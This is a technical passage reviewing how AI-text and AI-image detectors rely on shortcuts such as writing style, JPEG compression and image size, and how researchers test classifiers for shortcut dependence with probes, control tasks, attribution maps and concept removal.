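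One study found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three types of Czech detector, including a commercial one. The kind of text could matter far more than whether the writer was a native speaker. The study's simplest detector, based on word counts, flagged 8.7% of non-native essays and 6.2% of native ones, which wasn't a significant difference, but it flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021. It was trained mostly on news and magazines, with some fiction and non-fiction.

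*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), the largest recent study, compares two versions of the same document instead of two groups of writers. It uses 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers, each before and after professional editing by a native speaker. For documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Making the English sound more native reduced false positives with some detectors and increased them with others. The rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for a detector trained on MAGE, and rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a language model's token probabilities.

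The rates near 100% are weak evidence of how well those detectors can rank texts. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the same threshold of 0.5 for all of them, which may suit some detectors very badly. They tested no commercial detectors. They also had no comparison group of native writers, so they couldn't determine whether non-native writers face more false alarms overall. The amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in how much a detector's score changed.

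The 2023 finding is good evidence that some detectors were unfair to some writers, but its 61% is not a general error rate for non-native English writers. A study cited in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, by the British higher education think tank HEPI, found no false positives among 160 genuine student assignments, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2%. HEPI still concludes that false alarms are worst for students who learned English later.

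### Accusations of misconduct

False positives are most serious when a school or university uses them as evidence of cheating. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes an instructor, Hahn, who had worked with a student on the outline and drafts of a paper. Turnitin's tool then flagged most of the finished paper as AI-generated. Having seen the drafts, Hahn could reject the result. A plagiarism checker can show the source of a copied passage, but an AI-text detector gives only a score, which the student has no direct way to disprove.

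How far a flag can be trusted depends on the detector's false positive rate for similar writing. If 10% of essays are machine-written and a detector catches 80% of those, 90% of its flags are correct at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 31% are correct at a rate of 20%. Turnitin reports a rate below 1% for whole documents, but that is an average over all submissions, and the rate for a particular course or group of students may differ.

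Running an essay through more detectors doesn't prevent false accusations. In Liang and colleagues' study, at least one of the seven detectors flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, so a teacher who kept trying detectors would nearly always find one that supported an accusation. Requiring all seven to agree would still have led to 18 false accusations. If the detectors' errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged the same essay in at most about three cases. Detectors that rely on similar cues tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

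Pudasaini and colleagues recommend that institutions require test results from the kind of writing they plan to check, and prohibit automatic penalties based only on a detector's score. They also recommend a minimum text length, because their classifier made many of its errors on very short texts. For individual accusations, they recommend human review and evidence of how the student wrote the text.

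## AI-image detectors that rely on compression and image size

Image generators leave faint regular patterns that a detector can legitimately use. But saving a picture as a JPEG or resizing it alters the same fine detail. In many datasets, the photographs and the generated images were processed differently before researchers collected them, so a detector can score well by recognising the processing. This shortcut is harder to isolate than line breaks in text, because removing the traces of processing can also remove the generator's patterns.

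### How enlarging an image leaves a trace

Many generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in several steps. One way to double the length of a signal is to insert a zero after every sample and smooth the result with a filter. Take the signal (3, 2, 1, 2), a slow wave around an average of 2. Inserting zeros gives (3, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0). The strength of each frequency in these eight samples is the size of

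Y(k) = Σ y_n · e^(−2πi·kn/8)

where k is the number of cycles across the signal and n runs from 0 to 7. Only the samples at even n contribute, and for even n, raising k by 4 leaves the exponential unchanged. Frequency 4 is therefore as strong as frequency 0, and frequency 5 as strong as frequency 1. In other words, the original spectrum now appears twice. The filter has to remove the copy. The table shows the strengths for frequencies 0 to 4 (5 to 7 mirror 3 to 1).

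| Step | Samples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros inserted | 3, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Ideal filter | 3, 2.71, 2, 1.29, 1, 1.29, 2, 2.71 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of neighbours | 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 16 | 3.41 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Uneven filter | 2.7, 2.5, 1.8, 1.5, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5 | 15.2 | 3.21 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.8 |

Filling each gap with the average of its neighbours leaves a copy of the wave at about a sixth of its strength. The uneven filter also multiplies the original samples by 0.9, so they average 1.8 while the filled-in samples average 2.0. In a picture, this alternation forms a faint checkerboard. A generator learns its filters during training, which does not guarantee that they are ideal.

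*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) traces the peaks in the spectra of generated images to these enlarging steps. The early evidence came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator. Newer diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, leave different traces that vary more from model to model. Zero insertion is also avoidable. A 2021 study largely removed the high-frequency discrepancy from GAN images by replacing zero insertion in the last enlarging step.

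Ordinary photo software also fills gaps by averaging neighbouring pixels when it enlarges a photograph. A leftover copy in the spectrum is therefore evidence that the image was enlarged, either by a generator or by other software.

### How JPEG and resizing change the same frequencies

JPEG compression divides a picture into 8 × 8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to very fine. It divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a quantisation table and rounds the result, then stores the rounded values in the file and the table in its header. If a coarse pattern has strength 23 and its table entry is 10, the file stores 2, which becomes 20 when someone opens the picture. If a fine pattern has the same strength but its entry is 60, the file stores 0 and the pattern disappears. Lower quality settings use larger entries, so weak fine patterns,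 including traces left by an image generator, tend to disappear first. Compression can also leave visible edges between blocks.

Resizing can be just as destructive. Averaging neighbouring pairs in the last row of the table gives (2.6, 1.65, 1.2, 2.15), which removes the alternation. The alternation is a high frequency in the image, whereas spectral bias concerns the frequencies of the function a network learns, so spectral bias gives no reason to expect a network to learn the alternation late.

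### Photographs saved as JPEG, generated images as PNG

GenImage, a standard dataset for training and testing detectors, combines photographs from ImageNet with pictures from eight generators. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, pointed out that the photographs are JPEG files, most of them at quality 96, while the generated images are PNG files, a format that loses no detail. They found a similar mismatch in the other five datasets they listed.

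When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated images in the test set, detectors trained on GenImage labelled many more of them as photographs, even at quality 95. Because compression might have erased the generators' traces, they repeated the test on uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney correctly recognised 80.5% of the uncompressed photographs, 94.8% after compression at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. This is strong evidence that the detector treated compression as a sign of a photograph. It also used other cues, since it recognised most of the photographs without compression.

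Image size was a second cue. Each generator in GenImage produces images of one fixed size, while the photographs vary in size. The detectors resize every input to 224 × 224 pixels. This leaves traces whose strength can reveal the original size. Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors generally made more errors on photographs close in size to the generated images they had trained on. The exception was Stable Diffusion, whose images are about as large as most of the photographs.

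To remove the format cue, Grommelt and colleagues trained new detectors using only photographs at quality 96 and generated images compressed to the same quality. The table gives average accuracy in per cent when they compressed the test images further. Guessing gives about 50%.

| Test quality | Original training data | Matched format |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9 | 67.2 |
| 80 | 50.6 | 59.4 |
| 60 | 50.6 | 55.1 |

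The original detectors were almost useless on compressed images, and the new ones were better but still poor at quality 60. On images with no further compression, matching the format improved accuracy across generators only slightly. The researchers then matched image size as well, for the three generators whose pictures are close in size to most photographs. Average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another, though both were trained on less than a quarter of the original images. This step also balanced the subjects of the pictures and changed how the detectors cropped them, so size may not account for the whole gain.

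Accuracy fell in one case, by about 7 points, when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on Wukong, a generator that produces images of the same size. Their earlier success on Wukong had apparently come partly from that shared size.

### A separate quantisation table for each class

The same kind of mismatch can remain even when every file is a JPEG. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (September 2026), Singh, Verma and colleagues tested a system that combines three open detectors. Their main test set contained 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces from the 2019 generator StyleGAN. The best single detector, a version of AIDE trained on images from the related generator ProGAN, had an AUROC of 0.9961, compared with 0.9896 for the combined system.

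After a reviewer asked about compression, Singh and colleagues examined the first 250 files of each class. All the photographs had one quantisation table and all the generated images had another. The entries summed to 1,483 for the photographs and 375 for the generated images, so the photographs had lost much more detail. A program could separate these files by reading only their headers.

AIDE analyses the fine residual noise in the pixels, which quantisation alters, although it doesn't read the header. Singh and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the 0.9961 comes from generation traces and how much from compression. AIDE was not trained on these faces, so it would have had to learn the compression cue elsewhere. This is possible because a widely used ProGAN dataset in Grommelt and colleagues' survey contains photographs that had mostly been saved as JPEGs and generated images that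 had not.

On a second test set of 80 screenshots, AUROC fell to 0.46 for the ProGAN version of AIDE and to 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.55) for the combined system. Both classes of screenshots had a similar processing history, so the detectors may have lost a compression cue. But the screenshots also showed different subjects and included images from newer generators, which could explain the drop equally well.

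The misclassified face images were more heavily compressed than the rest, with a median of 0.257 bytes per pixel against 0.359. However, 66 of the 106 errors were photographs, which were more heavily compressed to begin with, so this analysis doesn't settle the question either.

Singh and colleagues proposed re-encoding the real and AI-generated images identically and scoring them again, but had not done so. If the AUROC stayed near 0.996, the original difference in compression could not be essential to that score. If it fell, the result would be ambiguous, because the new compression might also have erased genuine traces of AI generation.

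### When compression seemed to help

Training-free detectors don't learn from labelled images, but a mismatched test set can still distort their results. Many of them use the autoencoder found in most diffusion models. These models work on a compressed version of a picture, which the autoencoder's decoder turns into pixels. A generated picture has already come out of such a decoder, so passing it through the autoencoder should change it less than it would change a photograph. The detector flags pictures that change little.

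In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang tested this method in June 2026 on 800 photographs and 700 generated images from GenImage. One version had an AUROC of 0.740 on the original files, 0.757 after compression at quality 70 and 0.762 at quality 50. Destroying detail appeared to make detection easier, which Zhou and Wang attribute to the format mismatch, since the photographs had already lost detail to JPEG compression and the generated images had not.

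They then re-encoded every image at quality 95 before applying the stronger compression. The same version now scored 0.749, 0.753 and 0.760, so the increase had halved from 0.022 to 0.011. Almost all of the remaining increase came from BigGAN, a GAN that produces images of only 128 × 128 pixels. Its AUROC rose from 0.879 at quality 95 to 0.979 at quality 50. The overall score of a second version of the detector, which measures change differently, fell as expected, but its score on BigGAN also rose, from 0.934 to 0.984.

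After re-encoding, the photographs have gone through JPEG compression twice and the generated images once, so their histories still differ. But all seven generators shared the same photographs, so double compression alone can't easily explain an effect confined to BigGAN. Zhou and Wang suspect an interaction between compression and the enlargement of small pictures. Another of their results makes size a likely factor. With the second version, the AUROC on BigGAN was 0.911 when they resized all images to 512 pixels and 0.528 when they left them at their original size. For Midjourney, whose pictures are large, the AUROC was higher at the original size (0.989) than after resizing (0.834).

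Before any further compression, re-encoding changed each detector's overall AUROC by at most 0.01. In this test, the format mismatch mainly distorted the claims about robustness.

### A trace that survives compression

A detector that relies on low-level detail isn't necessarily using a shortcut. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, averaged the power at each image frequency over all directions. In photographs, the power falls steadily towards the highest frequency. In images from GANs, diffusion models and other generators, it falls and then rises again at the very end. They measure this upturn, called spectral tail uplift, as

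uplift = log₁₀ S(1) − min log₁₀ S(ρ)

where S is the power, ρ is the frequency as a fraction of the highest one, and the minimum covers the last part of the spectrum. A steadily falling spectrum has an uplift of zero.

In their explanation, which doesn't involve zero insertion, the nonlinear functions between a network's layers create new frequencies. A linear filter can only strengthen or weaken the frequencies already in its input. Squaring a wave cos(kt), for example, is nonlinear and gives ½ + ½cos(2kt), which contains a wave of twice the frequency. A decoder alternates filters and nonlinear functions many times, so it can keep moving energy towards the highest frequencies.

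Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this on photographs passed through the Stable Diffusion autoencoder. The uplift was 0.14, or about 38% more power at the highest frequency than at the minimum. It fell to 0.00 when they removed the nonlinear functions and to 0.06 when they replaced the trained weights with random ones. Eight other autoencoders and similar networks gave consistent results. Because the input photographs were the same, differences in subject or file format can't explain these changes.

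They also compressed the autoencoder's output at JPEG quality 60 and still found a clear upturn. This is good evidence that the trace can survive ordinary compression, although the test used reconstructed photographs instead of images from complete generators. The photographs used for comparison had not received the same extra compression. Compressing both sets would show whether JPEG itself contributes to the upturn.

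### Separating generation from file history

Making two separate changes to a photograph can show whether a cue is legitimate or spurious. The first is to alter only its file history, for instance by saving it at a lower quality. The second is to run it through the generator's own processing, then give the original and the result the same file history. A legitimate cue should appear after the second change but not the first.

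Compressing photographs changed the verdicts of the detectors that Grommelt and colleagues tested, which shows that those detectors used compression as a shortcut. The spectral uplift depends on the decoder's nonlinear functions, which is some evidence that it is a real trace of image generation. Compressing only generated images can't show whether a detector relies on a shortcut or a real trace, because compression could remove either.

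Even a cue that passes both tests may not match the label people care about. Some editing tools replace one object in a photograph but pass the whole picture through an autoencoder, which leaves traces in the untouched background too. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that such edits were easier to detect when more of these traces remained in the background, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation is based on only four editing methods, but it suggests that detectors may respond to the autoencoder's processing rather than the edit itself.

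### Training on matched reconstructions

One remedy is to make the generated training images from the real photographs, so that subject and size no longer predict the label. In their method, B-Free, Guillaro and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to regenerate each of 51,517 photographs with the same content. They also made versions in which the model replaced an object, and in some of these they restored the original background. The table shows results for different kinds of training image, averaged over ten test sets. Balanced accuracy uses a fixed threshold of 0.5.

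| Generated training images | Added variations | AUROC | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From text paired with the photograph | none | 0.935 | 61.9 |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder | none | 0.946 | 80.7 |
| Photograph regenerated by diffusion | none | 0.947 | 81.4 |
| Photograph regenerated by diffusion | object replaced | 0.980 | 92.2 |
| Photograph regenerated by diffusion | more replacements, scaling, noise | 0.993 | 96.4 |

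Matching the content raised balanced accuracy by almost 19 points but AUROC by only 0.011. The detector trained on text-based images already ranked most pictures correctly, and matching mainly moved their scores to the correct side of the threshold. The variations then also improved the ranking. They helped most with DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 and FLUX, which probably differ most from the Stable Diffusion model that produced the training images.

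Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found that a photograph and its autoencoder reconstruction can match closely in their pixels and still differ in frequency. JPEG compression had weakened the high frequencies in the photographs, and the autoencoder put high-frequency detail back. An existing detector flagged 93% of the reconstructed photographs, but far fewer after the researchers removed a small part of the highest frequencies. A detector trained on such pairs could learn to treat rich fine detail as a sign that an image is generated, which would be another form of the JPEG shortcut.

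Their method, Dual Data Alignment (DDA), therefore replaces the highest frequencies of each reconstruction with those of the original photograph. It then mixes the two pictures:

mixed image = r · photograph + (1 − r) · reconstruction

The share r varies at random between zero and a chosen maximum. If a pixel has brightness 100 in the photograph and 110 in the reconstruction, r = 0.2 gives a blended brightness of 108. The remaining differences are small, so the detector has to learn subtle traces of the autoencoder. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' comparison on nine benchmarks, DDA averaged 90.0% balanced accuracy, compared with 74.4% for an earlier detector trained on plain reconstructions. The two detectors also use different networks, so the alignment may not explain the whole difference.

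DDA's frequency step also has a drawback, because it removes the part of the spectrum where the uplift occurs. Li, Zhang and colleagues added a second branch that receives the unaltered frequencies during training and is switched off afterwards. With the same larger network, this raised the average from 94.2% to 97.0%, but only to 94.4% when the branch lacked its component for the uplift. But the unaltered pairs still contain the mismatch that DDA was designed to remove, so the branch could have learned some of the JPEG cue too. The final detector lost only 2.4 points on GenImage when compression quality dropped from 100 to 60, which suggests that it didn't depend heavily on that cue.

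### Traces that belong to one decoder

Matched pairs can also tie a detector to the autoencoder that produced them. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) used a training-free score that measures how little an image changes when it passes through an autoencoder again. With the generator's exact decoder, the score caught 94% to 100% of images from four Stable Diffusion models at a 5% false positive rate, but it caught only 7% to 42% with nearly identical versions of the same decoders.

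Detectors trained on pairs transfer better than this, but unevenly. In *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the released versions of B-Free and DDA on 16 generators. Both were about 98% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but on CycleGAN, an older GAN, accuracy fell to 74.5% for B-Free and 61.4% for DDA. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compared two detectors that differed only in how the researchers had altered the photographs. The one trained on autoencoder reconstructions did better on diffusion images, while the one trained on outputs from SRGAN, a GAN that sharpens images, did better on GAN images.

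In Li, Yan and colleagues' comparison, B-Free scored 99.7% and DDA 51.6% on faces from the website Which Face Is Real. Singh and colleagues found that a StyleGAN test set drawn from the same website had a different quantisation table for each class. Unless the benchmark re-encoded these files, neither score cleanly measures how well the detector recognises generated faces.

Reconstruction leaves a trace in a picture but also smooths it, so a detector could learn to treat soft pictures as generated. To prevent this, Pandey added blurred photographs labelled as real, with the blur matched to the detail lost in reconstruction. The detector wrongly flagged 13% to 40% of degraded photographs when trained without these examples. With them, it caught 87.5% of GenImage's generated images at a false positive rate of 5%, although it had trained only on photographs and altered photographs. Its cue was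 legitimate, but one resize followed by JPEG compression, or a mild blur, still reduced the share it caught by 19 to 27 percentage points.

### Adding noise during training

Noise-based training is meant to suppress shortcuts without identifying them. Li, Yan and colleagues add small random changes to the features that a network computes from each image, arguing that this noise disrupts brittle shortcuts more than stable traces. They also train a second network to choose the noise. The table gives percentage accuracy on five benchmarks.

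| Benchmark | No noise | Random noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGCDetect | 95.6 | 96.4 | 97.4 |
| AIGIBench | 85.7 | 87.5 | 91.2 |
| Chameleon | 77.5 | 83.7 | 92.4 |
| SynthWildX | 91.0 | 92.1 | 95.3 |
| WildRF | 91.6 | 91.6 | 97.5 |

All these detectors were trained on photographs and their autoencoder reconstructions. Even without noise, accuracy was 95.6% on AIGCDetect, which includes many GANs, so a detector trained on pairs from a single autoencoder can still transfer to other generators. The choice of network and other training details evidently also affect transfer.

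The evidence that noise works by suppressing shortcuts is indirect. Li, Yan and colleagues point out that the training loss drops sharply within about 100 steps without noise and more slowly with it. But a detector could also learn an easily found legitimate trace quickly. The network that produces the noise also receives the correct label ("A real photo" or "A fake photo"), so the noise could carry information about the label during training. A direct test would measure whether compressing a photograph still changes the trained detector's classification.

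### Benchmarks that image size can solve

The largest gain from noise was on Chameleon, a collection of web images that many researchers use as a realistic test. Pandey found that every photograph in Chameleon is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated images is. Checking the width alone would classify almost the whole benchmark correctly. This doesn't show that any particular detector uses the width. A detector that reads only a central crop can't measure it directly, but resizing photographs to a common width can still leave traces in the pixels. Without Chameleon, the average gain falls from 2.0 to 0.9 points for random noise and from 6.5 to 4.4 points for learned noise.

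The method used to match image sizes afterwards can change the result. In Synthbuster, another benchmark, the photographs are much larger than most of the generated images. When Pandey shrank the photographs to match, the detector trained on altered photographs caught 4.4 percentage points more of the generated images than a detector trained on 162,000 generated ones. When Pandey cropped the photographs instead, it caught 9.7 points fewer. Shrinking also changes a photograph's fine detail, while cropping preserves the detail but keeps only a small part of the scene, so neither method changes only the size.

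## How to test a classifier for shortcut dependence

Most tests for shortcuts support only one of three claims: that the data contains a cue, that the classifier uses it, or that the cue is missing or reversed in deployment. A test can also suggest a shortcut that isn't there or miss a real one.

| Test | Claim it can support | Main cause of false alarms | Main cause of missed shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
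| Surface baseline | Cue in the data | The surface difference is part of what the label means | The baseline lacks the relevant feature |
| Control task (random labels) | None directly; checks for memorisation | Random labels that are easy to read from the activations | The shortcut is a real pattern in the activations |
| Probe for the cue | Cue in the activations, not its use | The classifier ignores the cue | A linear probe can't read the cue |
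| Attribution map | Use, as a lead to follow up | The map highlights a cue the classifier ignores | The cue is diffuse or invisible |
| Concept removal | Use | Removal damages other features | Other features carry the same information |
| Counterfactual edit with a placebo | Use | The edit changes the meaning | A second cue is enough by itself |
| Retraining by layer | Use, in retrained copies | The copies differ from the audited classifier | The clean training data still contains the cue |
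| New sources | Failure in deployment | Harder examples or a misplaced threshold | The new source shares the cue |

Surface baselines are easy to run but can miss a cue. For example, the baseline for scientific abstracts doesn't use the words themselves, so it couldn't detect a telltale phrase such as "As an AI".

Researchers can test a classifier on new sources by, for example, leaving one dataset out of training and then testing on it. For deception detectors, they can also compare honest and deceptive answers from the same model. These tests can reveal a failure without showing its cause.

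### Control tasks for probes

A probe can score well because the activations contain the property it is looking for, or because it has enough weights to memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which one goes with which word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

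selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task are therefore not evidence that it extracted more grammatical information from the activations. When the network was cut to 10 hidden units, its selectivity rose to 16.6 points and its accuracy on the real task was 97.2%.

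Researchers can also design a control to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's chain of thought into another run will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position.

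The same design would suit Fomin's pool of malicious prompts, with labels shuffled within each dataset, because a probe can score highly on it just by recognising which dataset each prompt came from.

A safety probe that relies on a shortcut, such as a keyword or an instruction to role-play, will still do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, because the shortcut leaves a real pattern in the activations. The probe will therefore have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, which is too generous for safety probes.

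Low selectivity can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74.5% on a control task and looked the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

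### Cues that a classifier contains but may not use

Auditors often train a probe to detect the suspected cue in a classifier's activations. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show how this can raise a false alarm. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artefact, then audited it on test sets where the artefact was increasingly common among melanomas. The classifier stayed the same, but the linear probe's importance score for the artefact rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total for all the cues and classes. Their own method, which considers all the named cues and the label together, gave the artefact less than 1%.

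Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes also measuring the angle between the probe directions for the cue and the task. Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama and Gemma, to classify sentiment, with a cue added to 99% of the training examples. When the cue was capitalisation, the two directions became aligned, and Llama's accuracy on text without the cue fell to 49.0%, about chance. When the cue was a speaker label at the start of the text, the directions were nearly perpendicular, and Singh describes the damage as limited. Gemma kept an accuracy of 84.2%, but Llama was about 30 points less accurate without the label than with it, so perpendicular directions don't prove that a cue is harmless.

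### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each pixel or word by its contribution to the classifier's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. These maps can highlight a cue the classifier ignores, even though they look like a direct view of what it uses.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with and without a planted shortcut, such as a text tag. They added the tag to other images to confirm which classifiers relied on it. They then compared each classifier's attribution maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced its output, with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. In a dog-breed task, the gradient maps had a similarity to the ideal map of 0.71 for classifiers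 that used the tag and 0.76 for classifiers that didn't, where 1 means identical. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the four attribution methods reliably revealed it.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a classifier for use. Participants who didn't know about a possible shortcut did not clearly reject the defective classifiers, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who knew what to look for, only the group shown scores for named concepts, including the planted cue, rejected them.

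SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two popular methods, compare an example with a baseline and divide the difference in output among the features. A feature's attribution doesn't show how other changes to that feature would affect the output. Suppose a text detector's score includes a separate term g(n), where n is the number of line breaks, and the baseline text has none. For a text with four line breaks, both methods attribute g(4) − g(0) to the line breaks. If g(0) and g(4) are both 0 but g(8) is −3, the attribution is zero, even though adding four more line breaks lowers the score by 3. If g is instead 0 for no line breaks and 2 for any other number, the attribution is 2, but adding or removing one line break doesn't change the score.

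*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, some feature attribution methods can't be guaranteed to do better than random guessing at showing whether the output is sensitive to a feature near a given example. Running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can do better, and counterfactual edits also work this way.

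The theorem concerns the worst case, and attribution sometimes works. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted shortcuts of increasing strength in image classifiers. Its attributions to genuine concepts fell as the classifiers relied more on the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. For SAE features, the kind Fomin examined, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.26 between SHAP's importance scores and the measured effects of changing the features. SHAP also did not reliably show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. On text classifiers, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) found that attribution settings others had dismissed could outperform the recommended ones. An attribution method is therefore worth testing on a similar classifier with a known planted cue, to check that it finds the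 cue.

### Removing a concept from the activations

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test that removes a property from a model's activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. The usual method trains a linear probe for the property, subtracts the activations' component along the probe's direction, and repeats this until a new probe can no longer detect the property. Each round also removes some unrelated information.

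*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) measured this damage in the language model BERT. Erasing detailed part-of-speech information required removing 765 directions, which lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 14.6%. Removing 765 random directions lowered it even further, to 4.9%, so the first drop was no evidence that BERT used parts of speech. Mean projection, which removes one direction per class based on the class averages, needed to remove only 45. This lowered accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% for 45 random directions. As a second check, the researchers gave the model the correct part-of-speech labels after the removal, and accuracy recovered to 96.8%.

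Comparing against the removal of random directions can't correct for every error. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that when a cue is correlated with the main task, a probe for the cue can also learn the main task's features, even if the cue's own features predict the cue perfectly. Removing the probe's direction then damages a classifier that never used the cue.

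For example, suppose a guard's score equals a harm feature h and ignores a keyword feature k. Because keywords are common in harmful prompts, the keyword probe learns the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). A harmful prompt with the keyword has (h, k) = (1, 1). Its component along the probe's direction is 1.4, and removing it leaves (0.16, −0.12), so the guard's score drops from 1 to 0.16. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the guard relied on the keyword. A harmful prompt without the keyword goes from (1, −1) to (1.12, −0.84), which raises its score from 1 to 1.12, so the removal has made the guard's score depend on the keyword.

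Removing a feature can also understate a classifier's dependence on it. In Fomin's experiment, zeroing 14 shortcut features barely changed the results, probably because many others carried the same information. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe another cause in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Some parts of a language model counteract a signal in proportion to its strength. If one component adds 5 to a score and another responds by subtracting 2, deleting the first also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3. Ahmad and colleagues found 52 such counterweights among the 81 directions they examined in four models.

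### When removal comes too late

A removal test can also fail because it acts at the wrong depth. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, paired pictures with versions that lacked a cue, such as the background behind a bird. They kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the classifier's score for its original prediction, so the classifier demonstrably used the cue in every pair. Then, at one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free picture and measured how much of the cue's effect this undid:

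share undone = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

Suppose the score is 4 with the cue and 1 without it. If replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 1.3, it undoes 90% of the cue's effect. If replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 3.7, it undoes 10%.

In 86% to 93% of the pairs, the share undone eventually fell to a low level and stayed there. This happened at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and the type of network. Information about the cue had usually begun spreading to other locations before then. An auditor who replaced only the local activations near the output would see almost no change and wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored the cue. Language models also move information between tokens, so replacing the activations at a line break might fail in the same way,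 but Wang and Lu tested only image classifiers.

The subtitle of Wang and Lu's paper, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, applies to removal inside the network. If a picture is edited before the classifier receives it, the classifier has no earlier trace of the cue to keep using. Yet when Wang and Lu edited the input, the predictions still kept 36% to 41% of their original distance from the cue-free predictions. The most likely reason is imperfect editing, which could also distort a counterfactual test.

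### Which layers carry a shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured which layers carry a shortcut by training image classifiers partly on clean data and partly on data with a planted cue. In one experiment, small digits in the corner of each picture nearly always matched its class. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures misclassified 25.3% of clean test images, compared with 4.3% after training on clean pictures.

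The researchers divided the network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on clean data and the rest on skewed data. Training only the fifth block on clean data removed 66% of the increase, while training only that block on skewed data left 5% of it. The same block can therefore look crucial or almost irrelevant, depending on the comparison. No single block accounted for the whole shortcut in any of their experiments, and the blocks' separate contributions often added up to far more or far less than 100%.

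Early and middle blocks mainly made the cue available to later blocks, which lost features that would have worked on clean data. Training only the final layer on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the increase in errors when the cue was common. This helps explain why retraining the last layer on better-balanced data can work so well. But the method requires a clean version of the data, so developers must already know what the cue is. It also measures newly trained copies of the classifier. Tsoy and Konstantinov did not test any text classifiers.

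### A worked audit

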